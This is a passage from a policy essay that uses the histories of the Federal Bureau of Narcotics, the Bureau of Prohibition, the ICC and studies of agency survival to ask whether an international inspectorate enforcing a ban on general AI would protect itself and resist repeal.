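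The later fall in the hazard rate could mean that old agencies have become skilled at protecting themselves, as Downs thought, or that politicians have already closed the bad agencies and the survivors are safe because they do their jobs well. Carpenter and Lewis's model produces the fall without any self-protection by officials, so the long lives of old agencies are not good evidence of institutional self-interest. To show self-interest, a study would need to measure whether each agency's work was still worth doing, and none of these studies does.

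The model also implies a problem specific to bans. A sponsoring politician who learns about failures from scandals will hear about it if an inspectorate misses a covert AI project. But the politician could go decades without hearing that the inspectorate has kept a needless ban in place, because nobody can point to the particular cures or inventions the ban prevented.

### Whether a new mission saves an agency

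Boin and colleagues tested whether goal succession helps agencies survive by recording every change in the mission statements of the 142 independent agencies. They counted 1,029 minor changes and 153 major ones, and 42 agencies never changed their missions. Overall, adding or dropping purposes had no significant effect on survival.

Timing seemed to matter more. An agency that changed its mission a year before Congress passed a law affecting it had about seven times the usual risk of being closed, while one that changed its mission two years after such a law had about an eighth of the usual risk. The researchers concluded that agencies do best when they follow the legislature's lead, and that acting first may attract unwelcome attention.

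These estimates rest on few cases, since early changes of this kind occurred in only about 1 per cent of the years studied. The causation may also be reversed, with agencies already in trouble rewriting their missions to avoid closure. Even so, the results make it less likely that an AI inspectorate could secure its future just by announcing a new threat, and it would probably have to persuade its sponsor first.

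### International bodies

Scholars of international relations have also tended to assume that organisations created by treaty rarely die. *Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) checked this against 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2005, each with at least three member states and a permanent headquarters or secretariat. By 2015, 218 (39 per cent) had ceased to exist, at an average age of 23 years.

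Successors replaced 61 of the 218 bodies that ended, and another 40 merged with or joined an existing body, so nearly half left some organisation to carry on. Member states dissolved 58 outright, and 48 fell into disuse. Only four ended when their founding treaties expired, partly because few treaties set an end date.

Organisations ended most often around wars and political upheavals. About 29 per cent of existing organisations ended in the 1940s and 18 per cent in the 1990s, after the Cold War, compared with 5 per cent in the 1980s. Excluding replacements and mergers, security organisations had about 1.8 times the hazard rate of economic ones, and technical and scientific organisations had about half the rate of economic ones. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni suggests that a political shock can remove the whole reason for a security organisation, whereas states still need common technical standards.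 The Warsaw Pact, for example, dissolved in 1991 and left no successor. But NATO survived the loss of its rival and expanded.

The inspectorate in MIRI's draft treaty would be hard to place in these categories, because it would do technical work for a security purpose. It would probably also be large. *The Death of Major International Organizations* (Dijkstra and Debre, 2022) found that states dissolve major organisations at considerably lower rates than minor ones, and identified only 21 deaths of major organisations since 1815. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's count of closures is therefore probably a better guide to small bodies than to one that monitors the world's AI chips.

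Member states can also leave. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* studied withdrawals from 1815 to 2014 and found that one state's departure may make no difference to how long an organisation lasts, while several departures raise the risk that it will end. When the dominant state in a region left, the organisation sometimes reformed and became stronger. An AI treaty would be more vulnerable to withdrawals than most, since few states would keep limiting their own AI research if the United States or China left and resumed training.

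### Organisations that are neither alive nor dead

Counting only closures misses organisations that still exist in name but do almost nothing. The political scientist Julia Gray calls international organisations of this kind "zombies". In *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018), she classified international economic organisations from 1950 onwards and found about 52 per cent alive and functioning, 38 per cent zombies and 10 per cent essentially dead. Some zombies become active again. For example, the Arab Maghreb Union, a group of North African states, stopped holding meetings in 1994 and resumed them in 2012.

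Gray found that organisations were more likely to stay active if their secretariats could attract talented staff and make policy with some independence. An AI inspectorate would need both to do its job, so the qualities that make it effective might also help it last. But the link may exist partly because talented people prefer to work for active organisations.

In a policy brief for the United Nations University, Gray proposes judging an organisation by comparing its meetings and other activities with its past record. A sponsor could apply this test to an AI inspectorate by tracking how many sites it visits each year. If visits dwindled while the ban stayed in force, law-abiding laboratories would still obey the limit on computation, but a covert project would run little risk of discovery.

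## The Federal Bureau of Narcotics and the 1937 marijuana law

Histories of single agencies can show more about officials' motives than counts of closures can. Scholars have argued for decades about the Federal Bureau of Narcotics, which enforced American drug laws from 1930 to 1968 and campaigned for the federal marijuana law that Congress passed in 1937. In the 1960s two sociologists used it as an example of an agency that creates its own work. Historians have since found documents showing that the bureau at first opposed a federal marijuana law.

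### From a tax law to a narcotics bureau

The Harrison Narcotics Act of 1914 was a tax law. Anyone who sold or prescribed opiates or cocaine had to register with the Treasury, pay a small fee and keep records. Doctors could prescribe the drugs in the course of their professional practice, but the Act left unclear whether that included supplying an addict just to prevent withdrawal. Treasury officials argued that this was not professional practice, and the Supreme Court agreed in 1919. After that, enforcing the tax meant pursuing doctors and addicts as well as checking pharmacists' books.

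In the 1920s the Treasury's narcotics agents belonged to the agency that enforced the ban on alcohol. Congress gave them a separate bureau in 1930. It started with 271 agents, 426 office staff and a budget of $1,712,998, according to *Narcotics Enforcement in the 1930s*, an exhibit by the museum of the Drug Enforcement Administration, the bureau's successor. The first commissioner, Harry Anslinger, was a former diplomat who had also worked in alcohol enforcement. He led the bureau until 1962, so he both asked Congress for the marijuana law and ran its enforcement for the first 25 years.

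### Becker and Dickson on the bureau's motives

Howard Becker's *Outsiders* (1963) introduced the term moral entrepreneur for a person or body that campaigns to have some conduct defined and punished as wrong. Becker argued that shared values do not become laws by themselves. As Himmelstein (1983) summarises in *From Killer Weed to Drop-Out Drug*, someone has to publicise the wrongdoing, recruit allied organisations and win over the public. Becker thought the bureau had done most of this for the marijuana law.

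He didn't claim to know why. He wrote that it was enough to assume that officials saw a kind of wrongdoing that belonged in their jurisdiction and moved to put it there. But he also observed that enforcers in general have to justify their jobs. When they ask for money, they tend to alternate between claiming that enforcement is working and claiming that the problem is worse than ever.

In 1968 Donald Dickson argued that Becker gave too much weight to crusading individuals, and he offered an explanation based on budgets. In his view, a public agency depends on appropriations, and when these are at risk its officials try to change what legislators and voters believe. In the first of two such campaigns he described, narcotics officials used court cases and publicity to turn the Harrison Act from a tax into something close to a prohibition. Between 1918 and 1925, as the courts widened the law,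 their appropriations rose about fourfold, from $325,000 to $1,329,440.

The second campaign was against marijuana. The bureau's appropriations fell by more than $450,000, roughly a quarter, in the four years to 1936. In 1932 the bureau had wanted the states to deal with the drug. By 1937 it was asking for a federal law, although by Dickson's count all 48 states had already passed their own. Dickson took the timing as a sign that the bureau needed a new class of offenders to win back support in Congress.

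These figures fit other explanations too. A law that covers more people costs more to enforce, no matter who expanded it. The DEA Museum attributes the cuts of the 1930s to the Depression, which left the whole government short of money. If the cuts caused the campaign, officials should have turned to marijuana as their budget shrank, but in 1935, when it was already falling, they did the opposite.

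### The bureau resists a federal law

In a report published in 1932, the bureau complained that newspaper stories about marijuana tended to "magnify the extent of the evil". For most of the decade it urged the states to adopt the Uniform Narcotic Drug Act, a model law with an optional section on cannabis. Musto (1972) points out in *The History of the Marihuana Tax Act of 1937* that Anslinger was still recommending state action in the press in January 1937, the month he helped the Treasury prepare its federal bill.

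In 1935 two members of Congress from New Mexico introduced bills to ban shipments of cannabis across state lines. *The Marijuana Conviction* (Bonnie and Whitebread, 1974) quotes the bureau's advice that the Treasury should oppose both. The bureau saw no evidence of much interstate traffic and no need for such a law. Stephen Gibbons, an assistant secretary of the Treasury, overruled the bureau on the advice of the department's general counsel, Herman Oliphant. Anslinger's deputy and the bureau's lawyer had given the bureau's advice while Anslinger was abroad, but Anslinger himself had opposed a similar bill introduced in 1933.

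If the bureau had been looking for new work to restore its budget, it would have welcomed these bills, but its reasons for opposing them were still partly self-interested. Bonnie and Whitebread think Anslinger was protecting the Harrison Act, the source of the bureau's main powers. The Supreme Court had upheld the act by a narrow majority, as a tax on drugs that came almost entirely from abroad. Marijuana grew as a weed all over the country, and controlling it would cost far more than a tax could raise. If a court had recognized a marijuana tax as a pretext for regulation, it might have reconsidered the tax on opiates.

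Anslinger gave Musto further reasons in a 1970 interview. He recalled that marijuana had caused few problems outside the Southwest and West, and that he had doubted a law would do much about them. Heroin was a better target because it had no legal uses, so agents did not have to separate legal sales from illegal ones. For the same reason, he had fought off proposals to make the bureau responsible for barbiturates and amphetamines. By 1970 the marijuana law had many critics, which gave him reason to spread the blame for it, but the documents from 1935 support his account.

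In 1935, then, refusing new work served the bureau's interests. James Q. Wilson noticed the same preference for autonomy over growth at the FBI. This makes the theory of institutional self-interest harder to test, because a motive that can explain both the bureau's opposition in 1935 and its campaign in 1937 could explain almost anything. In this case, the legal risk helps to predict which position the bureau would take. Once officials had a bill that would not endanger the Harrison Act, they had much less to lose by supporting it.

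Finding such a bill took two years. In January 1936 Anslinger met experts in New York, who thought a law based on Congress's power over taxes or interstate commerce was almost hopeless. He proposed a treaty instead, since the Supreme Court had ruled in 1920 that Congress could regulate the hunting of migratory birds, normally a matter for the states, to carry out a treaty. But Mexico hesitated to sign a marijuana treaty, and delegates at a conference in Geneva that June outvoted the Americans.

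Oliphant then found a model in the National Firearms Act of 1934, which put a $200 tax on the transfer of a machine gun instead of banning it. The Supreme Court upheld that tax on 29 March 1937, and the Treasury's marijuana bill reached Congress two weeks later.

The Marihuana Tax Act became law that August. People who dealt in the drug had to register, pay a yearly tax and use official order forms. Each transfer to a registered person was taxed at $1 an ounce, and each transfer to anyone else at $100 an ounce. In his House testimony, printed as the *Statement of H. J. Anslinger*, the commissioner put the illegal bulk price at about $20 a pound, so the higher tax was about eighty times the price. Violations could bring a fine of $2,000 and five years in prison.

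### What the bureau gained

Anslinger also promised the House that enforcement would "not cost very much", because his agents were already in place around the country. Musto found no increase in the bureau's appropriations for several years after the Act. Dickson also accepted this, though he noted that appropriations had stopped declining.

These facts do not rule out a financial motive, since officials may have hoped for money that never came or feared deeper cuts without a new task. But it would be odd for Anslinger to invent a national threat to help his budget and then tell the committee that dealing with it would cost little. The low cost estimate may have helped the bill pass, which suggests that he cared more about getting the law than about getting money to enforce it.

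The bureau did gain jurisdiction over a drug that grew in almost every state, but this seems to have mattered less to Anslinger than the theory would predict. He told Musto that when an agent began making a series of marijuana arrests, he ordered the agent back to heroin cases.

The budget is therefore the least convincing in this case of the motives that economists and sociologists have proposed. The documents fit better with an agency that avoided a task until its superiors insisted, and then put its reputation behind the law they had chosen. Its officials would not have wanted Congress to reject a bill they had publicly supported.

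### Who raised the alarm

Becker's account depends on the bureau having created the concern about marijuana. Musto traced it instead to police and citizens in the Southwest, who associated the drug with Mexican immigrants and wanted the immigrants gone once the Depression had made jobs scarce. Local police complained to governors, who complained to the Treasury. In 1936 a newspaper editor in Alamosa, Colorado, wrote to ask whether the bureau could expand to deal with marijuana.

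Other scholars doubt that there was much alarm. In 1977 John Galliher and Allynn Walker found too little evidence of a national or local marijuana crisis to explain the Act. In *The Forbidden Fruit and the Tree of Knowledge* (1970), Bonnie and Whitebread counted only seven magazine articles on the drug between 1920 and August 1937. They concluded that the bureau had failed to arouse the public but had "hoodwinked" Congress. If Congress knew nothing about marijuana and no voters were demanding action, it could have learned of the problem only from the officials who wanted the law.

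Rathge (2017), in *Cannabis Cures*, found far more coverage in local newspapers. The New Orleans *Times-Picayune* alone mentioned marijuana in 845 articles between 1923 and 1935. By 1935 nearly every state had restricted cannabis in some way, and many of these laws were older than the bureau. Fisher, in *Racial Myths of the Cannabis War*, argues that state lawmakers acted mainly to protect white youth, and traces some early bans to New England, where a morality society campaigned for them.

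The two counts are compatible if marijuana was often discussed in New Orleans and Wichita but rarely in national magazines. In that case, people in some cities already feared the drug, and the bureau collected scattered local reports and presented them to Congress as a single national problem.

In their 1974 book, Bonnie and Whitebread suggested a less direct way the bureau caused the law. The bureau had spread frightening stories about marijuana to persuade the states to adopt the model act. They surmised that these stories built pressure for federal action, which the bureau did not yet want. Gibbons seems to have been affected by them. In October 1936 he wrote that if even a small fraction of what he read was true, the drug was "frighteningly devastating", and he pressed his colleagues for a law.

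An AI inspectorate could make the same mistake if it described the dangers of general AI in the most alarming terms to win one modest rule. Legislators might later refuse to let it relax any of its rules.

### The evidence given to Congress

On 14 January 1937, fourteen officials and consultants met at the Treasury to prepare the bill. Rathge quotes the transcript, in which a Treasury lawyer asked Anslinger whether he had many cases and added, "Horror stories – that's what we want." Anslinger had been collecting them for years. His best-known example was a young man in Florida who had killed his parents, two brothers and a sister with an axe, supposedly because of marijuana. Fisher recounts that the police had tried to have the man committed as insane a year before the murders, and that a psychiatric examination afterwards found a mental illness that was probably inherited.

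The Treasury also had a more moderate opinion from Walter Treadway, who ran the mental hygiene division of the Public Health Service. He had advised that marijuana did not produce dependence as opium did and that its social effects probably resembled those of alcohol. Musto notes that the Treasury had this opinion months before the hearings and that nobody from the health service testified.

In his testimony, Anslinger treated the evidence on each side differently. He dismissed a study by the psychiatrist Walter Bromberg, which had cast doubt on the link between marijuana and crime, partly because it was based on men in prison. A few minutes earlier, he had praised a report by the district attorney of New Orleans as one of the finest ever written on marijuana. That report's main evidence was that 125 of 450 prisoners there were addicted to the drug.

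He used statistics just as selectively. To show how fast the traffic was growing, he told the committee that New York State had seized 195 tons in a year, after previously seizing less than one. Bonnie and Whitebread point out that the bureau's figures for state and city seizures were erratic, with 391,787 pounds (about 195 tons) in one year and 256 pounds in another. They suggest that some officers had weighed whole plants and others only the dried tops, so the smaller figure might even represent more plants.

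This evidence does not prove that Anslinger was lying. Rathge argues that he took his claims from doctors, police reports and newspapers then considered reliable, and that he exaggerated by leaving out contrary evidence. At the January meeting, a pharmacologist from the National Institute of Health told him that prolonged use led to insanity in some cases. An official who heard this from an expert could sincerely think the law was necessary. But Congress received only the alarming part of what the Treasury knew.

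### The treatment of critics

William Woodward, a doctor and lawyer representing the American Medical Association, was the only witness to oppose the bill in the House. His testimony appears in the House Ways and Means Committee's *Taxation of Marihuana* (1937). He had helped draft the Harrison Act and had visited the bureau about ten times in the previous two years, yet he learned of the bill only after its introduction. He accepted that some people misused marijuana and that the number was probably rising, but he objected that the committee had heard newspaper stories instead of primary evidence.

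Woodward had made his own inquiries and learned that the Bureau of Prisons had no figures on prisoners who used marijuana. The Children's Bureau and the Office of Education had never had reason to investigate its use by children, and the Public Health Service had no record of marijuana addicts at the federal hospitals for drug users. He also disputed Anslinger's statement that every state had a marijuana law, since he had found two without one. His members had their own interest in the bill, which would tax doctors and add to their paperwork. He asked Congress to help the states enforce their laws or, failing that, to add cannabis to the Harrison Act.

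Committee members spent much of their time on whether Woodward spoke for his association. They confronted him with an editorial in its journal that had named marijuana as one of the two greatest drug problems of the day. Woodward replied that the editorial was summarising Anslinger's own annual report. A newspaper had already quoted the passage as medical opinion, and the quotation had entered the hearing record. Congress had therefore received the bureau's own view as if it were independent support for the bureau. A legislator overseeing an AI ban would need to check whether a warning that appeared in both a newspaper and a scientific journal had come from the inspectorate.

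When the bill came back to the House for a final vote, Fred Vinson, a member of the committee, told his colleagues that the American Medical Association supported it. The association had in fact repeated its protest to the Senate in writing that July (American Medical Association, 1937). Legislators, not the bureau, were responsible for this false claim, and they also chose not to call the officials Woodward had named.

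New evidence that appeared after the law passed was a better test of the bureau. New York's mayor, Fiorello La Guardia, had asked the New York Academy of Medicine to investigate marijuana, and its committee published *The Marihuana Problem in the City of New York* in 1944. Police officers studied how people used the drug in the city, and doctors gave it to 77 volunteers, most of them prisoners. The committee concluded that marijuana did not cause addiction in the medical sense or lead to heroin, was not a major cause of serious crime, and was not widespread among schoolchildren.

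The volunteers were few and in custody, so the clinical work could not show how the drug affected people on the street. It was still much stronger evidence than the bureau's newspaper stories. Anslinger condemned the report, and in 1945 the journal of the medical association, which had opposed the law eight years earlier, advised officials to disregard it. According to Himmelstein, the bureau's annual reports kept listing spectacular marijuana crimes until the early 1960s. In 1966 Anslinger's successor, Henry Giordano, was still telling the Senate that the drug could lead to murder.

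The bureau did change its position on one point, in a direction that favoured the ban. In 1937 a congressman asked Anslinger whether marijuana users moved on to heroin, and he said he knew of no such case. In 1955 he told a Senate subcommittee that long use did lead to heroin. He may have seen new cases by then. But officials who accept new evidence of danger and reject new evidence of safety will never see a reason to relax a rule.

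The bureau also tried to silence individual critics. Alfred Lindesmith, a sociologist at Indiana University, argued from the late 1930s that doctors, not the police, should deal with addiction. Galliher and two colleagues later studied the bureau's files on him and described a long effort to discredit him, including an approach to his university. Lindesmith kept his post and continued to publish. A less secure academic might have chosen another subject, and the public would not have known that any research had been lost.

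Anslinger may have believed that such critics endangered young people, so we cannot tell from his hostility whether he was protecting the bureau or its mission. Either motive would have done the same damage to the evidence available to Congress. The bureau had been reluctant to take on marijuana, but once the law passed, it defended the law for three decades against evidence that should at least have made the bureau less certain. Its record after 1937 therefore supports the worry about enforcers' self-interest better than the campaign for the Act does.

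### The prohibition outlives the bureau

In the 1950s Congress raised the penalties for marijuana. According to Rathge, a first offence of possession now carried two to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $20,000. In the 1960s white, middle-class students and professionals began to receive these sentences, and the law became controversial. Lindesmith remarked in 1967 that few people had worried while the police were sending poor city-dwellers to prison for the same offence.

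In 1965 Congress tightened control of barbiturates and amphetamines, which Anslinger had refused to take on, and the health department set up its own agency to enforce the new rules, giving the bureau a rival. In 1968 President Lyndon Johnson merged that agency with the Federal Bureau of Narcotics to form the Bureau of Narcotics and Dangerous Drugs in the Justice Department.

The ban also outlasted the statute that created it. In 1969 the Supreme Court struck down the Marihuana Tax Act, and in 1970 Congress passed a new law that put cannabis in the most restricted class of drugs. By then Anslinger had been out of office for eight years and his bureau had been closed for two, so their self-interest alone cannot explain why the prohibition survived. However, the agency that replaced the bureau had much the same interest in keeping it.

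## The Bureau of Prohibition and the repeal it did not stop

Until 1930, federal narcotics agents were a small branch of the force that enforced the national ban on alcohol. From January 1920, the Eighteenth Amendment to the Constitution banned making, selling or transporting alcoholic drinks. In 1929 Congress raised the maximum prison term for a first offence from six months to five years. The Twenty-first Amendment ended the ban in 1933, although thousands of officials earned their living enforcing it.

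### An agency with constant turnover

Congress gave enforcement of Prohibition to the Bureau of Internal Revenue, the Treasury's tax agency, over the objections of its commissioner, Daniel Roper. The bureau's Prohibition Unit became a separate Bureau of Prohibition in 1927 and moved to the Justice Department in July 1930. The *Report on the Enforcement of the Prohibition Laws of the United States* (1931) covers the agency's first decade in detail. It was produced by the National Commission on Law Observance and Enforcement, a presidential inquiry that historians usually call the Wickersham Commission after its chairman, the former attorney general George Wickersham. The staff figures below exclude narcotics agents, but the budgets include them, and they account for about 10 per cent of the total.

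| Year to June | Total staff | Turnover in enforcement jobs | Dismissals for cause | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1921 | 2,285 | 96% | 194 | $7.1 million |
| 1924 | 3,261 | 28% | 159 | $9.0 million |
| 1927 | 3,981 | 38% | 196 | $13.3 million |
| 1930 | 4,386 | 23% | 85 | $15.0 million |

The first agents got their jobs without civil service examinations, and most earned between $1,200 and $2,000 a year. They received no special training until 1927. That year the staff had to take an examination to keep their jobs, and 59 per cent of those who took it failed. By June 1930 the agency had made 17,972 appointments and dismissed 1,604 people, about one for every eleven appointments, on grounds that included bribery, theft and perjury. The commission pointed out that these were only the offenders who were caught.

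The bureau's workforce had a weaker stake in the ban than its size suggests. Of 2,278 people serving in April 1930, more than half had joined since the start of 1928, so few had built a career on prohibition. Agents who took bribes had a strong interest in keeping the ban, since the bribes depended on it, but their conduct helped to discredit it. Turnover and dismissals fell after civil service rules arrived in 1927, but work at the bureau was only starting to become a stable profession when repeal came.

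### What officials did to defend the ban

In January 1929, senators proposed to give the bureau an extra $25 million. According to Time, its usual budget was $13 million to $15 million a year, so the increase would have nearly tripled it. The treasury secretary, Andrew Mellon, advised against the increase, though a budget-seeking official of the kind Niskanen described would have accepted it. In a letter that the Treasury Department (1929) released to the press, Mellon said that Congress should wait for surveys of where the money would be useful, and that some of it might do more good in the overcrowded courts.

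The ban's supporters outside government wanted the money more than Mellon did. The newspaper report *Drys Ask Mellon to Reconsider Opposition to Prohibition Increase* says church and temperance leaders told him the average citizen would doubt his zeal if he refused it. The Senate approved the increase, but the House rejected a similar sum by 239 votes to 145, according to the New Zealand newspaper Dominion's *Prohibition Law* (1929). Congress did provide a smaller amount, and the Treasury spent $1.7 million of it on 275 more agents. Time reported that arrests and prosecutions then fell below the previous year's level.

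Early in 1930 Mellon went further and recommended that Congress move enforcement to the Justice Department. Time's *Transfer Talk* reports that he told a House committee the Treasury had been an illogical place for it. The transfer took 2,263 field agents and 153 clerks from his department, by Time's count. But Mellon ran the whole Treasury, and prohibition was a small and embarrassing part of his work, so his willingness to give it up shows little about the people whose jobs depended on it.

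The two Treasury officials directly in charge of Prohibition enforcement, Seymour Lowman and James Doran, regularly called for more men and more money. A few months after the bureau moved to the Justice Department, their successors there, Gustaf Youngquist and Amos Woodcock, made the same request, as Time noted with some amusement. Since four officials in two departments asked for the same thing, the request probably had more to do with the post than with the person who held it. It may still have been justified, since the Wickersham Commission, whose members would gain nothing from a larger bureau, also recommended more agents and a substantially larger budget.

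The Justice Department also discouraged dissent among those who prosecuted offenders. Attorney General William Mitchell announced that he would not appoint regular drinkers or people with pronounced views against prohibition as federal prosecutors or marshals. A department can reasonably want prosecutors who obey the law they enforce, but excluding people for their opinions also kept out those most likely to tell the department that the law was failing.

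The bureau also published arguments for obeying the law. In June 1930 it issued a booklet, part of a series, called *Public Cooperation in Prohibition Law Enforcement*, about the help that business and civic groups were giving. That October it followed with the 57-page *Value of Law Observance*, which discussed the alcohol ban alongside laws on pure food, sanitation, gambling and prostitution. The bureau described all of these as laws that "by their very nature, restrict personal liberty". Grouping them with the alcohol ban made the ban look as ordinary as a food safety rule. The booklet's statistics covered deaths from alcohol, drinking in other countries and even car accidents in Massachusetts.

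The attorney general answered the Senate's request for information about the booklet in a seven-page letter in December 1931. The agency was using public money to promote the law that justified its existence, but the effort was modest compared with Anslinger's three decades of warnings about marijuana. It was also harder to sway readers about drink, on which almost everyone already had an opinion, than about marijuana, which few people in 1930 knew first-hand.

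### What the Wickersham Commission found

The commission used the bureau's surveys of conditions in nearly every state, and Woodcock wrote reports for it before he became the bureau's director. But it did not depend on the bureau for its evidence, because it also hired its own investigators and collected letters from governors, judges, police chiefs, employers and social workers. Although it could not compel anyone to testify, everyone it approached gave it a statement.

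The Wickersham Commission concluded in January 1931 that there was "yet no adequate observance or enforcement" of the ban. Respectable people were drinking openly in homes, clubs and hotels. Better organisation since 1927 had helped, but the commission doubted that any improvement in staff or equipment could succeed without the states' cooperation, and that cooperation depended on local opinion. Commission member Henry Anderson wrote in a separate statement that the country had "prohibition in law but not in fact".

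Even so, the commission opposed repeal. It credited the ban with closing the saloons, which it blamed for drunkenness and political corruption, and feared that repeal would bring them back. Some members wanted a further trial with more resources, while others thought the ban had already proved unenforceable and wanted to revise the amendment immediately. They agreed that any revision should give Congress the power "to regulate or to prohibit" alcohol, so that it could change the rules without another constitutional amendment. The White House released a summary that emphasised the opposition to repeal, according to an editors' note to Hoover (1931), President Herbert Hoover's message sending the report to Congress.

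The members had no careers in enforcement to protect, and they documented the ban's failure thoroughly, yet they still recommended spending more to enforce it. An independent review can therefore correct an agency's account of the facts without recommending an end to the ban.

### Why repeal came anyway

In 1930 repeal looked close to impossible because thirteen of the 48 states could block a constitutional amendment. Morris Sheppard, the Texas senator who had sponsored the Eighteenth Amendment, said that repeal had as much chance as a hummingbird had of flying to Mars with the Washington Monument tied to its tail.

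The Depression made the ban much more expensive. The Wickersham Commission noted that the liquor business had supplied more than a quarter of federal revenue for many years before the First World War. The income tax, which Congress introduced in 1913, had let the government do without that money, but income tax receipts fell by more than half between 1930 and 1932. Legal breweries and distilleries would provide both taxes and jobs.

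Repeal also had rich and well-organised supporters. The industrialist Pierre du Pont and John Raskob, who chaired the Democratic National Committee, helped finance the Association Against the Prohibition Amendment. Some of its backers hoped taxes on drink would replace taxes on their incomes. Pauline Sabin, a prominent Republican, founded the Women's Organization for National Prohibition Reform in 1929. It claimed more than a million members, which made it harder for the ban's defenders to say they spoke for women and families.

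These campaigners could easily show that the ban had failed, because voters saw illegal drinking for themselves. Anderson counted eight states, with a quarter of the country's population, that either had no enforcement law of their own, had repealed theirs or had voted to do so. The bureau's officials knew more than anyone about smuggling routes and illegal stills, but this expertise gave them little influence over the debate because voters did not need it to judge whether the ban was working.

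Franklin Roosevelt won the presidency in November 1932 on a platform that promised repeal. The following February, before he took office, Congress proposed the Twenty-first Amendment. It is the only amendment Congress has sent to state conventions instead of state legislatures. Rural areas, where the ban had the most support, were overrepresented in many legislatures, and the Anti-Saloon League had spent decades lobbying legislators.

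Most candidates for the conventions declared their side in advance, so the elections worked much like a referendum. About 73 per cent of voters chose repeal, and the thirty-sixth state ratified the amendment on 5 December 1933. No step required the bureau to agree to repeal or to find that alcohol had become less dangerous.

Congress had already loosened the ban by changing the definition of an intoxicating drink. The original law set the threshold at 0.5 per cent alcohol, which the Wickersham Commission admitted was somewhat arbitrary. In March 1933 Congress allowed beer of up to 3.2 per cent alcohol by weight, and legal sales began in April, eight months before repeal. A legislature could relax an AI ban in the same way, by raising the limit on computation without first abolishing the inspectorate.

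### Where the staff went

In 1933 the bureau's remaining agents spent a few months inside the organisation that became the FBI. Its director, J. Edgar Hoover, kept them apart from his own agents because he did not want their reputation for corruption to spread. The following spring they returned to the Treasury as part of a new Alcohol Tax Unit. ATF, the federal firearms and explosives bureau, traces its history to this unit. It says the agents included Eliot Ness, famous for pursuing the gangster Al Capone, and that he was soon promoted.

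After repeal, the government still needed officers to enforce alcohol laws. People kept distilling in secret to avoid the new taxes, and the government had to license and supervise an industry it had shut down for thirteen years. ATF's *Alcohol Tax Unit* describes both tasks. The unit later took on other work, including enforcing federal firearms laws from 1942. In 2003 the government split the unit's successor in two. ATF moved to the Justice Department, while a new Alcohol and Tobacco Tax and Trade Bureau (TTB) stayed at the Treasury. Alcohol provides 41 per cent of the tax TTB collects, according to the bureau's *Who We Are*.

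This is goal succession, and the new goal was useful. But it did not save every job. *The Badges Tell the Story*, a government history of the agency, refers to a "reduced force" returning to the Treasury. There is also little reason to think the prospect of new work persuaded officials to accept repeal. They could have guessed that the government would tax alcohol again, as it had before 1920, but nobody had promised them the job of collecting the tax.

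### Why the narcotics ban lasted

Prohibition was repealed while the narcotics laws survived, even though the agency enforcing Prohibition was much larger. When the two forces separated in 1930, the Bureau of Prohibition had more than 2,000 field agents and Anslinger's narcotics bureau had 271.

In 1931 the Wickersham Commission observed that narcotics brought smugglers enormous profits and were easier to hide than liquor, which should have made the narcotics laws harder to enforce than prohibition. But it thought those laws had the advantage of determined public support everywhere, whereas a majority in most large cities opposed prohibition. Drinkers were numerous and included business leaders, professionals and legislators, while people addicted to opiates were few, and most voters regarded them as criminals or patients. The marijuana laws, too, became controversial only when middle-class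 students began to go to prison.

Leadership turnover could also have affected the outcome. Anslinger ran his bureau for 32 years, while prohibition's 27 districts had 91 changes of administrator in just over three years, so he had more time to win allies and build a reputation. But even an excellent Bureau of Prohibition would have faced millions of voters who wanted a legal drink, so the difference in public support is the better explanation.

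### Which of these conditions an AI ban might share

A ban on general AI would almost certainly have wealthy opponents. Companies and investors who expected to profit from the technology would have at least as much reason to pay for a repeal campaign as du Pont did. Some might support the ban, however, if licences for tool AI protected them from competitors. The need for tax revenue would probably create less pressure for repeal than it did in 1932, when legislators remembered how much liquor taxes had raised. Legislators considering the repeal of an AI ban would have only forecasts of what general AI might bring in.

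Public opposition would depend heavily on the wording of the ban. Drinkers knew what Prohibition had taken from them, but fewer people would miss a superintelligence that had never existed. A ban confined to superintelligence might therefore meet as little popular resistance as the narcotics laws did. A definition as broad as the one in Sanders and Casar's bill, which might cover systems already in use, could turn millions of users into opponents because they, like the drinkers, would be losing something they already had.

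The failure of an AI ban would also be harder to see than the failure of Prohibition. Inspectors would have a better chance of enforcing the ban, at least at first, because training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips, whereas anyone could make alcohol in a kitchen. If they failed, the evidence might be one covert project rather than illegal bars across the country. Voters would need experts to tell them how well the ban was working and whether it was still necessary, and many of those experts might work for the enforcement body.

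A ban passed as an ordinary statute would be easier to repeal than a constitutional amendment, but an international ban would have no equivalent of the state conventions. Member governments would have to negotiate its end, probably with advice from the treaty's own technical staff. The treaty's drafters could reduce the governments' dependence on that staff by setting a date for an outside review and a vote by the member states.

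Voters ended Prohibition because they disliked it and the government needed money, even though drinking still caused harm. That was a defensible choice about a familiar risk, and individual states could stay dry. The same pressures could end an AI ban while the danger was still real. Legislators could have tightened the alcohol laws again if repeal had gone badly after 1933, but a mistake with superintelligence might leave nobody able to restore the ban.

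## The Interstate Commerce Commission, 1887 to 1995

Freight rates interested far fewer voters than Prohibition did. Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) in 1887 to regulate those rates and protect farmers and merchants from railway monopolies. Trucks began to break the monopolies after the First World War. Congress responded by putting trucks under the commission too, and did not close it until 1995.

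### From protecting customers to protecting railways

*Abolishing a Federal Agency* (Hogue 2024) traces the commission's history. In the 1880s several railways connected cities such as New York and Chicago and either fought ruinous price wars or agreed to fix prices. Most rural areas had only one line, which could charge very high rates because farmers had no other way to move their crops. State governments tried to control the rates, but in 1886 the Supreme Court ruled that they could not regulate traffic between states. Congress passed a federal law the next year.

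At first the commission could declare a rate unreasonable but could not set a new one, and it needed a court to enforce its orders. The Hepburn Act of 1906 gave it the power to set maximum rates, and in 1910 Congress let it suspend rate increases for up to ten months while it investigated them. Its staff grew from 279 in 1907 to 2,243 in 1916.

Congress had created the commission to keep prices down, but the Transportation Act of 1920 also gave it the power to keep them up. Congress now wanted a financially healthy railway industry, so it told the commission to set rates that would give the railways as a whole a fair return on their capital. The act also let the commission set minimum rates, which protect a company from cheaper competitors.

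During the 1920s trucks took a growing share of freight, and the Depression then halved the railways' business between 1929 and 1932. A merchant who could send goods by truck no longer had to accept the railway's price. The commission endorsed regulation of trucking, although it admitted in 1932 that there was "substantially no demand" for regulation to protect trucking customers from high charges. The demand came chiefly from the railways, which wanted the government to stop truckers from charging so little.

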